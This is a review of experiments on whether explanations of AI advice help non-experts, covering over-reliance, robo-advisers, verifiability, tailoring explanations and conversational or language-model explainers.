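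People could also try harder when the decision is real. Nobody in these experiments had lost a university place or paid Marianne's premium, and someone refused a loan may study the reasons more closely than a participant earning a few pounds. She will also have a firm idea of why the bank refused her. Unlike the participants in the admissions study, she will see the name of every feature.

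## Experiments on decisions

To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to include some wrong advice from the AI. If the AI is always right, people who follow it blindly do as well as people who understand it.

The figures in this table are invented. People make 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right in 80 of them, first without explanations and then with them:

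| | People accept the advice | People reject the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (80 cases) | Appropriate reliance: 60 without explanations, 72 with | Under-reliance: 20 without, 8 with |
| Advice is wrong (20 cases) | Over-reliance: 8 without, 14 with | Appropriate reliance: 12 without, 6 with |

With explanations, correct decisions rise from 72 (60 + 12) to 78 (72 + 6), so the explanations would look successful in a study that measured only accuracy. But people have become worse at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations, they accepted 75% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice; with them, they accept 90% and 70%. Accepting all the advice would have produced even more correct decisions, 80. If the AI were right in only 60 cases, the same change in behaviour would lower the number of correct decisions from 69 to 66.

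*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) cites four studies from 2020 and 2021 in which explanations made people more inclined to follow an AI even when it was wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that earlier studies had found gains from explanations only where the AI alone did better than both the person and the human-AI team. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their results.

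Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging each act of reliance by how the case turned out. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other doesn't. By the usual definition, following the advice was appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told the cases apart. They propose judging reliance by whether the person followed the AI in the kinds of case where it could be expected to do better than the person. Most experiments still judge by outcome, because that requires only a list of right answers.

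### A robo-adviser that gives good and bad advice

Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023) ran the most complete test with non-experts, a French study titled *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*. They asked people what they needed from an explanation, built explanations to match, and measured the effect. The published account of the hospital project does not include that last step.

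The study concerned life insurance, which in France is mainly a way of saving. Customers' money goes into a mix of safe and risky investments, and many now choose the mix with a robo-adviser, an online tool that asks about their finances and recommends a plan. French law requires the seller to explain why the plan suits the customer.

Bertrand and colleagues built a simplified robo-adviser called Robex with the help of the ACPR, the authority that supervises French banks and insurers. Bertrand's slides from an early stage of the project, *Towards Informed Decision-making*, describe a rule-based system that works much like the invented loan formula, giving points for answers about things such as the customer's age, goal and attitude to risk. The finished version chose among five fictional plans with different levels of risk.

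To improve Robex and its explanations, the researchers interviewed six experts in consumer protection and five novices. Bertrand (2023) summarised both sides' concerns in a talk about the project, *Quel degré de contrôle*. The supervisors concentrated on risk. They thought that such tools were already too complex even for the people who sell insurance, and that explanations based on the customer's characteristics suited the legal duty to give reasons. The users worried about whether they could follow the explanation, how little they knew about finance and how little it interested them. The explanations therefore linked the customer's answers to the plan, defined the important terms and described the effect of the more complicated answers.

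The experiment had 256 paid participants, most of them financial novices. Each answered questions about their own situation, received one recommendation and said whether it seemed to suit them. Half got good advice, from rules that the researchers had developed with experts. The other half got a plan that was too risky or too cautious for them. Within each half, participants saw one of four versions:

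- a chart linking their characteristics to the level of risk
- a similar chart in which they could change some answers, such as the amount or the goal, and see the advice change
- the same information as sentences in a chat
- no explanation

In the question bank's terms, the first and third versions answer *Why*, and the second adds *What if*. Everyone also saw a description of the plan and some definitions, so the people without an explanation still had some information to use.

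Afterwards, participants took a short test on the plan, with questions such as how risky it was on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated their trust in Robex.

The explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding of the plan or their ability to accept good advice and reject bad advice. According to ACPR's *La motivation du conseil par les robo-advisors* (2023), the chat version increased people's trust in unsuitable plans. People also understood the facts about unsuitable plans less well than those about suitable ones. People with less education understood unsuitable plans less well than others did and were more likely to accept them.

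With only 32 people in each of the eight groups, the study could have missed a modest benefit, though it is more convincing evidence against a large one. By a rough calculation, chance alone could make the acceptance rates of two such groups differ by more than 20 percentage points. Combining the three kinds of explanation gives a comparison of 96 people with 32, but even that could easily have missed a 10-point fall in how often people accepted bad advice.

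### Why the explanations didn't help

For an explanation to work, according to Bertrand, the customer must understand the recommendation, then understand the reasons for it, check whether those reasons are relevant, and finally adjust their trust. Several biases can interfere, including a tendency to accept whatever an automated system proposes and the illusion of explanatory depth. She suggests that people may have trusted the chat because the format was familiar or seemed human. The charts were more concise, but some people found them hard to read. The experiment did not test these suggestions.

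Checking the reasons is probably the hardest part for a novice. A customer who learns that a long savings period raised the recommended risk still has to judge whether it should have, and by how much. That takes financial knowledge, which the users had said they lacked. A *Why* answer can therefore be accurate and easy to read without helping a novice reject a bad plan.

The result also complicates the case for putting charts into words. Bertrand presents it as qualifying Szymanski and colleagues' finding that lay users understand text better than charts. Both findings can be true, since a format can be easier to understand and also more persuasive when the advice is bad.

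### Clients with real money

Nobody in the Robex experiment invested anything. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a later trial on the site of a leading French robo-adviser, where 3,856 clients signed 4,645 savings contracts over 105 days. About 87% of the clients counted as novices in financial experience, although about 40% counted as knowledgeable based on their answers to questions about finance.

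The site randomly assigned clients to see either a bar chart of the factors behind their recommended risk level or no explanation. Clients accepted the recommended level for 55.3% of contracts with the chart and 54.6% without it. The true difference probably lies between a fall of 2 percentage points and a rise of 3.5. The chart did not lead clients to look at other options more often either.

Other factors were more closely associated with clients' decisions. The odds of accepting the advice were 37% higher on a phone than on a computer, and 39% higher for first-time users than for returning ones. Many of the clients who rejected the advice went straight to an all-share portfolio, so they may have decided before seeing any recommendation.

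The trial did not measure appropriate reliance, because Boulu-Reshef and colleagues recorded whether clients took the advice but had no independent judgement of whether it was good. The chart could have led some clients to accept sound advice and others to reject unsound advice without changing the overall acceptance rate. The explanation was also less personal than Robex's. It showed the average weight of each factor for everyone with the same risk level, so clients could not see how their own answers had determined their risk level. The analysis covers only people who signed a contract, so it misses anyone the chart put off altogether. The two groups signed similar numbers of contracts, however, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

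### What people already know about the task

If novices fail because they can't judge the reasons, explanations should work better on familiar subjects. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared four common types of explanation on two tasks. In one, people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and in the other they judged which type of tree covered an area of forest. Most people have some idea of what leads to crime, but few know which trees grow at which altitude.

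In their view, a good explanation should improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognise when it is uncertain, and help them trust it to the right degree. On the task people knew little about, many of the explanations achieved none of these aims. On the more familiar task, showing how much each feature contributed to a prediction achieved more of them, while counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the model to the right degree.

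This is a warning against giving lay people explanations that worked for experts. But familiarity is not enough for good decisions. Fok and Weld list both of Wang and Yin's tasks among those where people with explanations failed to do better than the person or the AI alone. Someone with a wrong intuition about crime may just become surer of it when an explanation reflects it.

### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

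*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, a multiple of the typical spread in scores. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 |
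| People with AI against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to this result, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both.

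Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI. The AI alone was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People spotting fake reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, the people who most need the AI's help are the least able to tell when it is wrong.

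The finding on explanations is less decisive than it sounds because Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The effects varied widely, so an average near zero could include some explanations that help and others that do harm. The experiments also predate most research on today's chatbots.

### Can the person check the answer?

Fok and Weld offer a theory of which explanations help. An explanation improves a decision, they argue, to the extent that it lets a person *verify* the AI's answer with less effort than finding the answer from scratch. Whether it faithfully describes the AI's reasoning matters much less for a single decision. These examples are based on theirs:

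| Question for the AI | Explanation | Can the person check the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a way through this maze? | A route drawn on the maze | Yes, by following it |
| Where was Albert Einstein born? | A sentence from a trusted source | Yes, by reading it |
| Is this film review positive? | The phrases that influenced the AI most | No, because the rest of the review may point the other way |
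| Will this defendant reoffend? | The features that mattered most | No, because nobody can know yet |

If the AI shows its route through the maze, you can quickly confirm a good answer instead of having to trust the AI or solve the maze yourself. You can then save your effort for the mazes where the AI went wrong, and so do better than either you or the AI would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than you are. The check can only confirm that there is a way out, since a route that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is no other.

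Feature importance seldom allows such a check. At best it exposes an obvious fault, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But an AI can also make a mistake for a plausible reason or reach the right answer for a bad one. Someone who spots a bad reason still has to solve the problem alone.

Fok and Weld tested the theory against 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let people check the AI's answer, and people with the AI did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and they outperformed both. In the remaining three, people outperformed both without being able to check the answer, but they did equally well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

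This split is impressive but may be too clean, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking. The five successes also came from mazes and from questions with definite answers, which differ from predictions about crime or income in many other ways. A better test would keep the task the same and vary only how easy the answer is to check. Fok and Weld propose one in which people have to decide which of three exits from a maze is nearest. Drawing the route to only one exit shouldn't help, but drawing the routes to all three should.

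The theory fits the Robex results, because a novice can't confirm that a savings plan is suitable by reading which of their answers counted most. It also loosely fits the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people caught more of the AI's mistakes when they had similar plates to compare by eye.

The best challenge comes from Berger, Burton and colleagues' (2026) reanalysis of Vaccaro and colleagues' data, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, they did worse with the AI than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.31). When they had both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than that benchmark (*g* = 0.30). Without explanations, feedback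 seemed to make little difference.

If this pattern is real, people can learn over many cases which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes, and so check the adviser even when they can't check each answer. That would be a substantial exception to Fok and Weld's theory, though it keeps the idea that people need some way to verify what they are told.

The evidence is still tentative. Only 24 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and the plausible range for their average runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no gain. None of the studies assigned feedback at random. Berger and colleagues say that experiments must do this before anyone can conclude that feedback caused the difference.

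Non-experts often lack feedback on their decisions. Robex's customers made one decision each. A real saver may wait 20 years to find out how a plan performed, and even then a good result could be luck. A loan officer or job counsellor handles many cases and could learn from them if someone reports the outcomes.

Another possibility is to tell people in advance where the AI is weak. In a 2025 experiment by Rieger and colleagues, cited by Berger and colleagues, explaining an AI's weaknesses improved the joint performance of people and AI in a control task. Fok and Weld compare this to experienced photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it fails there. The hospital clinicians had asked for this kind of information. It belongs under *Performance*, the category that IBM's designers ranked last.

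### Purposes other than better decisions

In nearly all these experiments, the participant receives advice and then decides, but the refused loan applicant is responding to a decision the bank has already made. She may want to know whether the refusal was lawful, whether to appeal, or just that someone can give her a reason. An explanation that revealed a payment wrongly recorded as missed would be very useful to her, even though it wouldn't help anyone judge the model's accuracy. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to plant errors in participants' records and count how many the participants found and had corrected.

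Fairness and accountability also need their own measures. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) defines accountability as the ability to determine whether a decision met specific standards, so that someone can be held responsible if it didn't. An auditor could use explanations for this even if they didn't help any customers. Some people would add that an institution owes a reason to anyone it refuses, as a matter of respect. An experiment could test whether people feel more respected when they get a reason, but not whether they are owed one.

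Bertrand identifies three aims behind the duty to give reasons in the French rules on life insurance: to help customers understand, to help them trust the advice to the right degree, and to make sellers more accountable. Her experiment casts doubt on the first two and did not test the third. A written reason leaves a record that a supervisor can inspect years later, even if the customer never read it.

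## Experiments on tailoring explanations to the person

The experiments on decisions mostly compared averages, which can hide opposite effects. If a chart had helped half of Robex's customers reject bad advice and misled the other half, the study would have shown no effect. The results therefore don't rule out the idea behind the question bank, that an explanation fitted to the person or the question works better than one version for everyone.

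To support this idea, it isn't enough to show that people respond differently to an explanation. The best explanation also has to differ from person to person, as these invented quiz scores illustrate:

| | Score with a chart | Score with a text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan quiz, younger people | 12 | 14 |
| Loan quiz, older people | 8 | 10 |
| Insurance quiz, younger people | 10 | 8 |
| Insurance quiz, older people | 10 | 12 |

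On the loan quiz, age makes a large difference, but everyone should get the text. On the insurance quiz, younger people need the chart and older people need the text. A researcher who tested only the chart on that quiz would find no difference between the two age groups.

### Age, personality and reading ability

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) looked for characteristics that might be worth tailoring explanations to. They recruited 149 people through Prolific, most with little experience of AI, and gave them 20 minutes to check comments that a model had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Everyone saw the same type of explanation, with the ten words that mattered most according to LIME highlighted in the comment and ranked in a bar chart. Participants then took a 15-point test on how the system worked and rated their trust and understanding.

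The researchers recorded age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. Only age and openness (roughly, curiosity about new ideas) were clearly related to measured understanding. People 30 years older scored about two points lower on average, and more open people also scored lower. Nimmo and colleagues suspect that measurement error explains the odd result for openness, since their ten-item questionnaire measures that trait less reliably than the others. Age and personality together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores, and the characteristics predicted trust and perceived understanding even less well. People's ratings of their own understanding were almost uncorrelated with their scores (a correlation of 0.01).

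Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and that designers should first deal with the larger differences between groups such as data scientists, domain experts and auditors. The experiment included only lay users, so it cannot support the advice about differences between groups. It is also a weak test of whether experience with AI matters, because nearly all participants rated theirs at 4 or lower on a scale from 0 to 10. Everyone saw the same type of explanation, so the study could also have missed a pattern like the one in the insurance quiz.

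Conati, Barral and colleagues (2021) reached a more hopeful conclusion about tailoring in *Toward Personalized XAI*. They studied a tutoring program that teaches computer science students an algorithm for solving puzzles in which each choice limits the others. The program tracks how students work and gives them hints, such as suggesting they use the reset button less. The researchers added as many as six pages explaining why a student had received a hint and how the program had chosen it. On one page, students read that the program predicted they would learn less than others.

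Of 72 students, 25 worked well enough that they never received a hint. That left 30 who could open explanations and 17 who could not. Six of the 30 never opened them. Some said the hints were clear enough, and others hadn't wanted hints. The remaining 24 looked at the explanations for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint, but individual averages ranged from under a second to 140 seconds.

Conati and colleagues compared these 24 students with the 17 who had no explanations. The 24 trusted the hints more, found them more helpful and were keener to have them again, but they did not learn significantly more. Their scores rose by 49% of the possible improvement, against 45% for the others (p = 0.7). The better ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because leaving out the six removed some students who disliked the hints from one group, while similar students probably remained in the other.

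The researchers tested 11 characteristics and found three that seemed to matter:

- Students who enjoy mental effort, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition, looked at the explanations for longer.
- Less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations, and more conscientious students tended to learn less.
- Good readers found the hints less confusing with explanations, while weaker readers found them more confusing.

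The results for conscientiousness and reading ability would justify tailoring if they are reliable, because the same explanations seemed to help some students and hinder others. But they come from 41 people, and the researchers corrected their statistics for the number of outcomes, not for the number of characteristics. Even if none of the 11 characteristics affected learning, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result. The effect of reading ability is easier to believe, because the explanations contained a lot of text.

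The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the studies measured different things. Nimmo and colleagues examined who understands one explanation of a comment filter, and their test was about the AI. Conati and colleagues examined who benefits from having explanations of a tutor's hints, and they tested students on the algorithm they were learning. Both sets of results would make sense if most personal traits matter little and a few matter for particular tasks, such as reading ability when the explanation is long.

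Even when a trait affects how users respond to explanations, tailoring the explanations to it may be unnecessary. Conati and colleagues describe two music recommendation studies by Millecamp and colleagues. In one, users had to open the explanations themselves, and need for cognition affected how confident they were in their playlists. In the other, the explanations were always visible, and this effect disappeared. The trait may have mainly determined who opened the explanations, so showing them to everyone could be simpler than giving each user a personality test.

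### Tailored against untailored

Other experiments have compared tailored explanations with standard ones, which neither of these two studies did, and the results are mixed. Tintarev and Masthoff, whose work Conati and colleagues summarise, compared explanations that mentioned only the attributes a user cared about with explanations that mentioned all the relevant ones. People were more satisfied with the tailored explanations, but no more satisfied with the items the system recommended. Nimmo and colleagues cite an experiment by Takami and colleagues on a program that recommended learning materials. Explanations tailored to the student's personality worked better than conventional ones.

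Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, cite studies of explanations that change during a conversation. In one, these explanations did not consistently lead to better understanding than fixed ones. In another, interactive explanations could improve measured understanding but took longer and left people less satisfied.

### How a system answers a question

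A system that lets people ask questions can find explanations that answer them, without guessing what people want from their age or personality. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues described a conversational agent that uses the question bank. Because people rarely phrase a question as the bank does, the researchers added paraphrases of each question and checked their quality. They also surveyed the technical literature for methods that could answer each question, much as the mapping guide does for designers.

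Suppose that the refused loan applicant types "What sank my application?" An agent of this kind has to:

1. recognise that this means the same as the bank's question "Why is this instance given this prediction?"
2. look up a method for that question, such as feature importance
3. find any details the method needs, in this case which application she means
4. run the method on the model
5. put the result into words, for example by inserting the names of the top features into a prepared sentence

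Each step can go wrong. If the agent mistook her question for *How to be that*, she would get a correct answer to a question she hadn't asked. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) acknowledge that the original agent's prepared sentences were inflexible and made for a poor experience, and that it could not answer questions that required knowledge from outside the system. An applicant who asked what "credit utilisation" means might get no useful reply.

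Newer systems, such as SimXAI, use a language model to recognise the question, which works better with unusual wording. But the user still has to ask a question, so these systems are less helpful to people like the Vienna interviewees who sensed a gap in their knowledge but couldn't say what it was.

### Choosing questions against reading a report

Mindlin and colleagues tested whether people learn more when they choose the questions. In April 2024 they recruited 200 people through Prolific and analysed the results of 107. A model used details such as age and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first guessed the incomes of ten people without help, which showed how well they could do using common sense. They then studied the model's predictions for ten more cases, with explanations. Finally, they returned to the original ten people and guessed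 the model's prediction for each.

One group clicked on prepared questions, most of them similar to those in the question bank, and read the answers in a chat window. The other group got all the same explanations at once in a report. The two groups' first guesses were about equally good, but the chat group ended with higher measured understanding (p = 0.004). The chat group's perceived understanding and confidence were no higher.

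This experiment directly compares explanations that follow a person's questions with one version for everyone, and its results favour letting people choose. One weakness is that the researchers excluded 93 people, including those who justified their final answers by a feature that was random noise. Misreading the explanations could cause that mistake, so the exclusions may have removed more struggling participants from one group than from the other.

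In the chat logs, participants with the best scores more often asked a *What if* question about changing a single feature. The more questions people asked about particular features, the better they tended to score (a correlation of 0.51), although diligent people may simply ask more and learn more. Yet both the best and worst performers rated the single-feature *What if* answers as the least useful.

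### More trust in wrong advice

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, by He and colleagues, tested chat in a decision task. The experiment had 306 participants, more than three-quarters of them without a background in machine learning. They judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right in seven of the ten. There were five versions:

- no explanation
- a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, which people could open one at a time
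- a chat in which people clicked on questions based on the bank's categories
- the same chat, adapted to the three features that the person had named as reasons for their own first decision
- a chat in which people typed freely and GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since overtaken, ran the same explanation tools and discussed the results

The second and third columns cover only cases where the participant at first disagreed with the AI. They show how often people ended up with the right answer, averaged across participants.

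| Version | Switched when the AI was right | Held firm when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all cases | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 |
| Chat with prepared questions | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 |
| Chat adapted to the person's reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 |
| Chat with a language model | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 |

Every form of explanation made people clearly worse at keeping their correct answers when the AI disagreed. The language model had the worst effect, clearly worse than the dashboard's. People who used it gave up nearly nine in ten of the correct answers that the AI disagreed with. They also took the most time, an extra 40 minutes, but made about as many correct decisions as people without explanations. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.059), and no group did as well as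 the AI alone.

The experiment did not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the chat led to better understanding than the dashboard. The dashboard group and the two groups that used chats with prepared questions did not differ significantly on any measure of understanding. The language-model group did worse than all three of these groups on a measure of how closely the three features people relied on matched SHAP's ranking. This measure is rough, since someone can know which features matter most in the model and still base their own decision on others. The researchers also added the language-model version as a follow-up outside their registered plan, so its results are a little less certain.

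The adapted chat, another direct test of tailoring, differed from the ordinary chat only in steering people towards the features they had cited themselves. The two groups relied on the AI in much the same way.

These results don't contradict Mindlin and colleagues' finding. Their comparison group had to read everything at once, while the dashboard in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* already let people choose one explanation at a time. The benefit may therefore come from choosing, and a chat window may add little. The two studies also measured different things, and someone who has learned to predict a model's output may still not know when that output is wrong.

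### A chatbot that corrects misreadings

A person who has misread an explanation often has no reason to ask about it. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this problem in *Explanation Navigator*. Two years earlier, Xuan had led the experiment in which 200 people inferred more from explanations than they contained. In the new study, the researchers first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored requests for a higher credit limit. Each person studied three kinds of explanation of one applicant's score and used each one to answer four questions. No single kind of explanation was enough to answer all four.

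Participants seldom noticed when an explanation didn't answer their question. One explanation showed curves of how the score would change if one feature changed, and all nine people used it to work out which feature had mattered most to the existing score. They took a steep curve as a sign of importance. But a feature can have a strong effect in general and explain nothing about a particular case. For example, a missed payment can't explain why two loan applicants got different results if both had missed one.

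Putting all three explanations on one dashboard did not reliably correct these mistakes, because people picked a favourite and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably correct them either. One participant read about feature importance in the chat and still preferred to work it out from the curves.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the person's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and then shows one that can. They tested it with 316 people, who saw either a feature-importance chart or the curves. A third of the participants had no chatbot. Another third had a version that explained the limits but offered no other explanation, and the rest had the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about new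 applicants without the chatbot. For six of these, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people got those six right:

| Help received | With the feature-importance chart | With the curves |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 29% | 16% |
| Chatbot that explains the limits | 50% | 34% |
| Chatbot that explains the limits and shows another explanation | 66% | 61% |

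The full chatbot's lead over the limited version is the most reliable result, because people spent similar amounts of time and asked roughly 12 questions with either one. The gain over no chatbot could partly come from the extra minutes of practice. With the feature-importance chart, people's score on the questions the explanation could answer rose from 68% to about 80%. That score should have fallen if they had just learned to choose "cannot tell" after the chatbot had said so repeatedly.

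People who learned only about that chart's limits understood it better than people who had no chatbot, but they rated the same chart as less detailed. The full chatbot removed this drop. There was no clear difference with the curves. A company that chose its explanations by customer ratings would therefore have a reason to leave out the warning about limits.

Xuan and colleagues' experiment had no group whose chatbot showed another explanation without mentioning the limits of the first. They had tried that only in the nine interviews, so the experiment cannot show whether people need to be told about those limits. It also didn't test tailoring directly, because nobody received the same corrections as a fixed text. That comparison would be worth making because about 78% of the questions people asked the two chatbots went beyond what the explanation on the screen could answer, and if most people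 make the same few mistakes, a short printed note might prevent many of them.

### Data stories

Putting an explanation into a story is another way to make it easier to understand. Chao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning*, compared ordinary SHAP plots with "data stories" about predicted house prices. Each story contained the prediction, the reader's *Why not* or *What if* question, and a conclusion written by a language model. People rated both forms on a questionnaire, and the researchers analysed 379 responses.

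For *Why not* questions, 76% agreed that the story was easy to understand, against 66% for the plots. For *What if* questions, the figures were 74% and 67%. The average differences were small, about 0.15 on a five-point scale. People also rated the stories as more useful, but the difference was clearly more than chance only for *What if* questions.

These results are for perceived understanding and perceived usefulness, since nobody took a test. The stories also included SHAP plots, so the study compared a plot alone with a plot and text. The result is consistent with Szymanski and colleagues' earlier finding that lay users did better when a chart came with text, though that study measured actual understanding. Chao and colleagues' study provides no evidence for tailoring explanations to the person, because everyone with the same kind of question got the same story, written for a general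 audience of non-experts.

### Language models as explainers

A language model could tailor an explanation to each reader, explaining why a loan was refused in simple words to one applicant, in Turkish to another and with all the figures to a loan officer. For *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care and spoke to six AI experts. They recommend explanations that adapt to the person and also show why a recommendation makes sense in that person's field, instead of how the algorithm arrived at it. The paper includes design principles and sample screens but no test of whether such explanations improve understanding.

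A good medical argument for changing a dose may have nothing to do with why the model recommended the change. If the recommendation is wrong, a system that explains why it makes sense could persuade a nurse to follow it. Meske and colleagues recognise this danger but leave open how designers can keep such explanations faithful.

Designers can reduce the risk by limiting what the language model does. In Explanation Navigator, the model interprets the question and words the reply, but standard explanation tools calculate every number and draw every chart. This keeps the model from introducing errors into the numbers and charts, though the text around them may still be wrong. GPT-4 also had real explanation tools in the loan experiment, but its users were still the most likely to abandon a correct answer.

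One of the house-price stories drew a wrong conclusion from correct numbers. According to SHAP, the number of rooms lowered the predicted price by 1.77 (in thousands of dollars), while two features of the neighbourhood raised it by 1.02 and 0.75, so the three cancelled out exactly. The language model's conclusion attributed the "higher prediction" mainly to these three features. Chao and colleagues had fixed the rest of the story with a template, so the conclusion was the only part the model was free to write. A non-expert would have little chance of noticing the error, but a program could catch such errors by comparing the direction claimed in each sentence with the sign of the number it describes.
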